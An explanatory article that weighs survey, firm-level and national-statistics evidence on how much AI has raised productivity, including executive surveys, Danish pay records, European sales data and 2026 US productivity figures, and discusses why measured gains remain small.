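An AI assistant that helps a support desk solve 15% more problems an hour improves a small part of most companies and a much smaller part of a national economy. Most executives report that AI has not yet changed their company's productivity. US productivity has grown faster than before the pandemic, but economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, think this is mainly due to causes other than AI.

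### What executives report

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked the same questions of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran the surveys in three of the countries, which helped recruit chief executives and finance chiefs without payment.

Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI. But 89% of executives reported that it had no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on the number of employees. The average gain in sales per employee was 0.29%. Executives expected a further 1.4% over the next three years, and those in the US expected 2.3%.

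These averages are rough because executives chose between no effect, a change of less than 5% and a change of more than 5%, and the researchers counted the last two as 2.5% and 7.5%. An executive whose company had gained 0.5% might well have chosen "no effect". If all of the 89% who chose "no effect" had gained 0.5%, the average gain would be about 0.7%, which is still small.

The forecast deserves more caution because AI's effects are newer and harder to predict than sales, which Yotzov and colleagues show executives predict fairly well a year ahead. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce over the following year. Tinkoff and colleagues found in 2026 that about half that share said it had. US employees also predicted a smaller productivity gain over three years than the executives did, 0.9% compared with 2.3%, according to NBER's *Global Evidence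 on Business Use of AI* (2026).

Even estimates of the share of firms using AI vary widely. Yotzov and colleagues put it at 78% in the US, while the Census Bureau's figure for December 2025 was 18%. A year later, the Census figure had reached about a quarter, according to Fortune. Part of the difference is that most US businesses are very small. In February 2024, the Census figure was 5% of businesses, but 9% when larger employers were given more weight. Yotzov and colleagues also counted robots and self-driving vehicles as AI.

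Near the end of 2025, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues asked 734 finance executives in the US how much AI had changed output per worker (*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, 2026). As a second measure, they asked how much AI had changed revenue and the number of employees, and subtracted the change in employees from the change in revenue to get the change in revenue per worker.

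Executives estimated that AI had raised output per worker in 2025 by an average of 1.7% at companies with fewer than 500 employees and 2.1% at larger ones. But their answers about revenue and employment implied a gain of only 0.6%, rising to 1.8% in 2026.

Baslandze and colleagues think revenue is probably lagging behind real improvements in how people work. Executives expected a revenue gain in 2026 close to the output gain they reported for 2025, which fits a lag of about a year. But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives, so it can't confirm the gain they reported for 2025. They may have overestimated what AI had done, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

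### Are companies making more money?

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with at least some of their organisation's operating profit. This was about the same as a year earlier, although the share of organisations using AI on a large scale had risen from 38% to 44%. Only about 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant.

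In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. That figure and the 37% could both be accurate, since saved time adds to profit only if it leads to useful output. Few employees could trace the effect of their saved time on the company's profit, so the 37% partly reflects opinion.

A better-known and much more negative result came from MIT research, which ITPro reported had found that 95% of AI pilots failed to deliver productivity gains. The figure comes from a July 2025 report by MIT's NANDA project, based on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at conferences and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

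The 95% is a share of all organisations, including the roughly 40% that never looked into AI tools built for particular business tasks. About 60% had looked into such tools, 20% had tried one in a pilot, and 5% had one in use that they believed had clearly improved productivity or profit. So about a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded.

The figure also leaves out general tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot, which about 40% of organisations had put into use. The researchers judged success by what people told them rather than by company accounts, and leaders who attend conferences aren't a random sample. The report is reasonable evidence that few organisations had a specialised AI tool with a large, obvious benefit by mid-2025, which is consistent with McKinsey's 6%, but it doesn't show that 95% of AI projects lose money.

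### Danish pay records

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links surveys of Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours, so it doesn't rely on opinions about how chatbots affect either. The latest survey, from late 2024, covers 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including software development, customer support, law and teaching.

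One study compared how earnings and hours changed among chatbot users and similar non-users after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It found no difference as of December 2024 and ruled out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for people who reported large benefits. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use also had no unusual change in employment or total pay.

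An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, estimated that users saved an average of about 3% of their working hours, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. There was no reason for paid hours to fall, because 85% of users reported spending the saved time on other tasks. Fewer than 10% reported taking more breaks.

This conflicts with the Bank of Korea survey, from which Suh and Oh concluded that workers mostly used the saved time as leisure. The conflict may arise because people don't like to admit to extra breaks. But Suh and Oh inferred the leisure after finding no link between time saved and output, and workers could also have spent the saved time on tasks that added little to output.

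Some of those tasks existed only because of AI. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks as a result. Checking AI's work and making sure its use followed the rules made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks. Ten percent of teachers who had never used a chatbot also had extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to students' use of it.

Pay may have stayed the same because a time saving of 3% is small and employers don't have to share it. If all the saved time became useful output and employers passed half of its value on to workers, pay would rise by 1.5%, which is too little for the study to rule out. So the finding is good evidence against large raises but compatible with a modest gain in output. Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't check output directly because their data on firms' finances stopped in 2022.

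The 2026 version also reports that chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots helped them enter jobs that would otherwise have required more expertise. But people often change jobs to get a raise, and ambitious workers may be quicker both to use chatbots and to change jobs. Too few chatbot users switched to affect average earnings, and the records end before the coding agents of 2025 and 2026 came out.

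### Sales figures from European firms

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, used firms' sales and staff numbers instead of asking managers about AI's effects. Their data come from an investment survey matched to company accounts and cover more than 12,000 firms in the EU and US between 2019 and 2024.

European firms that used AI had about 16% higher sales per employee than similar-sized firms of the same age, industry and country. AI users were also richer and more profitable, which explained most of the gap. Adjusting for assets, profits, debt and investment reduced it to 2.8%.

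To better isolate AI's effect, the researchers matched each European firm with five similar American ones. If most of the five used AI, they counted the European firm as an AI user, whether or not it was one. They did this because American firms' choices shouldn't depend on how well a particular European firm is doing. With this method, they estimated that AI raised sales per employee by 4%, with an interval from roughly 0.4% to 8%. Value added per employee, which excludes the cost of bought-in materials and services, rose by 3.4%. Employment didn't change significantly, and average pay was about 3% higher.

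The matching doesn't fully solve the problem, because it may credit AI with some of the benefits of good management. The researchers matched European firms to American ones partly by whether a firm innovates, how much it invests, whether it raises money from investors and whether it formally tracks its own performance. A European firm that does all of this is therefore more likely to count as an AI user, and would probably be more productive even without AI.

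The survey also combined AI with "big data analytics", and much of the data predates ChatGPT. The result is therefore some evidence that data-heavy automation benefits firms, mainly medium and large ones, but little evidence about Copilot licences or coding agents. The 4% is a one-off difference in level, so it doesn't mean adopters grow 4% faster every year.

### US productivity in 2026

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose about 1.2% in the third quarter of 2026, which would come to 4.9% over a full year at the same pace, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output grew while total hours worked stayed the same, as would happen if AI let companies produce more with the same staff.

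However, companies can also meet a sudden rise in demand for a few months without hiring anyone. The last quarter with growth this fast was the third quarter of 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The estimates also change a lot. A month earlier, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported a rate of 3.6% for the same quarter.

Longer periods are more informative. Productivity was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, and it has grown by an average of 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. After almost seven years, output per hour is about 5% higher than it would have been at the old rate. US executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had raised their firms' productivity by a little under 0.3%. If that is representative, AI accounts for only about a twentieth of that 5%.

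Fed economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also judge that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, reports that when the revised figures came out in December, economists and policymakers still spoke of large gains from AI as something they expected in the future.

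The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. The sector includes software companies, whose developers were among the first to use AI heavily. But it also includes companies that develop and sell AI, which Carollo and colleagues note now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. If such a company doubles its sales with few extra staff, the sector's productivity rises even if its customers gain nothing.

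Companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). These mentions are weak evidence of a gain, because investors like to hear them.

### How a real gain shrinks in a national average

Suppose a country has 100 workers who each produce the same value. Five have jobs like customer support, where AI raises output by 15%. Another 35 use AI for email, documents and research. They save 3% of their time, as the Danish users did, and half of that becomes useful output. The other 60 don't use AI.

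| Group | Share of workers | Gain in their output | Addition to national output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs like customer support | 5% | 15% | 0.75% |
| Other AI users | 35% | 1.5% | 0.53% |
| Everyone else | 60% | None | None |
| Whole country | 100% | | 1.3% |

If the gain arrives evenly over three years, it adds about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth. That would be valuable, since a country growing by 1.5% a year would grow by 1.9% instead, but it would be hard to identify because revisions to the data can be almost as large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated US productivity growth over the year to the third quarter at 2.1%, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. A month later, with better data, it revised the estimate to 2.4%.

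Individual companies have the same problem. If the oven company's sales rise or fall by 8% a year depending on how many restaurants open, nobody could find a 1% gain from AI in its accounts. Some of the 89% of executives who reported no effect could have missed a gain for this reason.

A very large effect would be easier to see in national statistics. Yotzov and colleagues cite a 2023 forecast by Briggs and Kodnani that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for ten years. Growth since 2019 has been only 0.8 points a year faster than before, so an effect of that size has almost certainly not arrived yet. They also cite Acemoglu's much lower estimate that AI will add at most 0.66% in total over ten years to a measure of productivity that also accounts for capital. National statistics could not distinguish an effect that small from zero.

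### Why haven't the gains been larger?

Most people still use AI very little. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and US employees for 1.8 hours. Even if AI doubled what employees got done in those 1.8 hours, they would produce only 4.5% more in a 40-hour week. Companies also spend little on it. In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, the typical small company planned to spend $357 per employee in 2026 and the typical large one $258, about the price of a $30-a-month licence for each person.

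Light use therefore explains a lot, and employers can increase use. At Danish workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, 7% of workers used them daily. Where the employer encouraged their use, bought a company version and provided training, 28% did, and 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. Workers who were keener on chatbots may have chosen employers that encouraged them, but the gap is large. Hours of use will also become a worse measure as agents spread, because an agent can work for an hour after someone spends two minutes instructing it.

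Another common explanation is that the gains take time to appear. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economists call this the productivity paradox. US productivity did surge in the late 1990s, after companies had spent years buying computers and changing how they worked. According to the related idea of a "J-curve", measured productivity can dip before it rises. If a company's staff save 2% of their time with AI but spend 2% learning, checking and reorganising, its output stays the same until that extra work is finished.

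The Danish data fit this account, since about 26% of the new AI-related tasks involved building AI into the workplace. McKinsey's survey fits it less well, because the share reporting some effect on profit didn't begin to rise, as it should have if last year's adopters were now getting through the difficult stage. One year may be too short to tell, but unless the account specifies when the gains should appear, any disappointing result could be attributed to delay.

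The 1990s are also an imperfect guide, because much of the productivity gain then came from companies giving each worker more equipment. In Baslandze and colleagues' data, extra capital accounts for only about 15% of the gain that executives expect from AI, because most companies rent AI by subscription. Companies that subscribe can start more quickly than those that had to buy computers, but a subscription doesn't by itself change how a company works.

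Bottlenecks matter in software, where Chen and Stratton found that the amount of finished work rose much less than the amount of code. Approvals, meetings and slow customers could plausibly hold back other work in the same way, though nobody has measured this as carefully outside software.

Workers may also keep part of the gain as free time at their desks, which the statistics still count as hours worked. Workers in general don't seem to have received the recent productivity gains as pay. US pay per hour rose by 0.7% after inflation in the year to the third quarter, while productivity rose by 2.4%. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. AI may have little to do with this, but these figures make it less likely that higher wages have absorbed a large hidden gain.

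Competition can pass the gain to customers instead. Suppose every accounting firm learns to prepare a tax return in half the time and halves its price. Each accountant prepares twice as many returns but brings in no more revenue, so executives would see no gain in sales per employee. National statistics should still show higher productivity, because they adjust output for changes in prices. Competition can therefore explain flat company results, but it can explain a small national effect only if statisticians miss the price cuts.

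Improvements in quality are easier to miss in both company results and national statistics. A clearer report or a more thorough legal check adds nothing to revenue if the client pays the same fee, and price statistics rarely capture such improvements. Baslandze and colleagues found that productivity gains were most closely associated with developing better products and reaching customers, rather than with cutting costs, so some of the benefit may well be better quality. But customers who notice a better product often buy more of it or pay more for it, so a large improvement in quality should eventually add some revenue.
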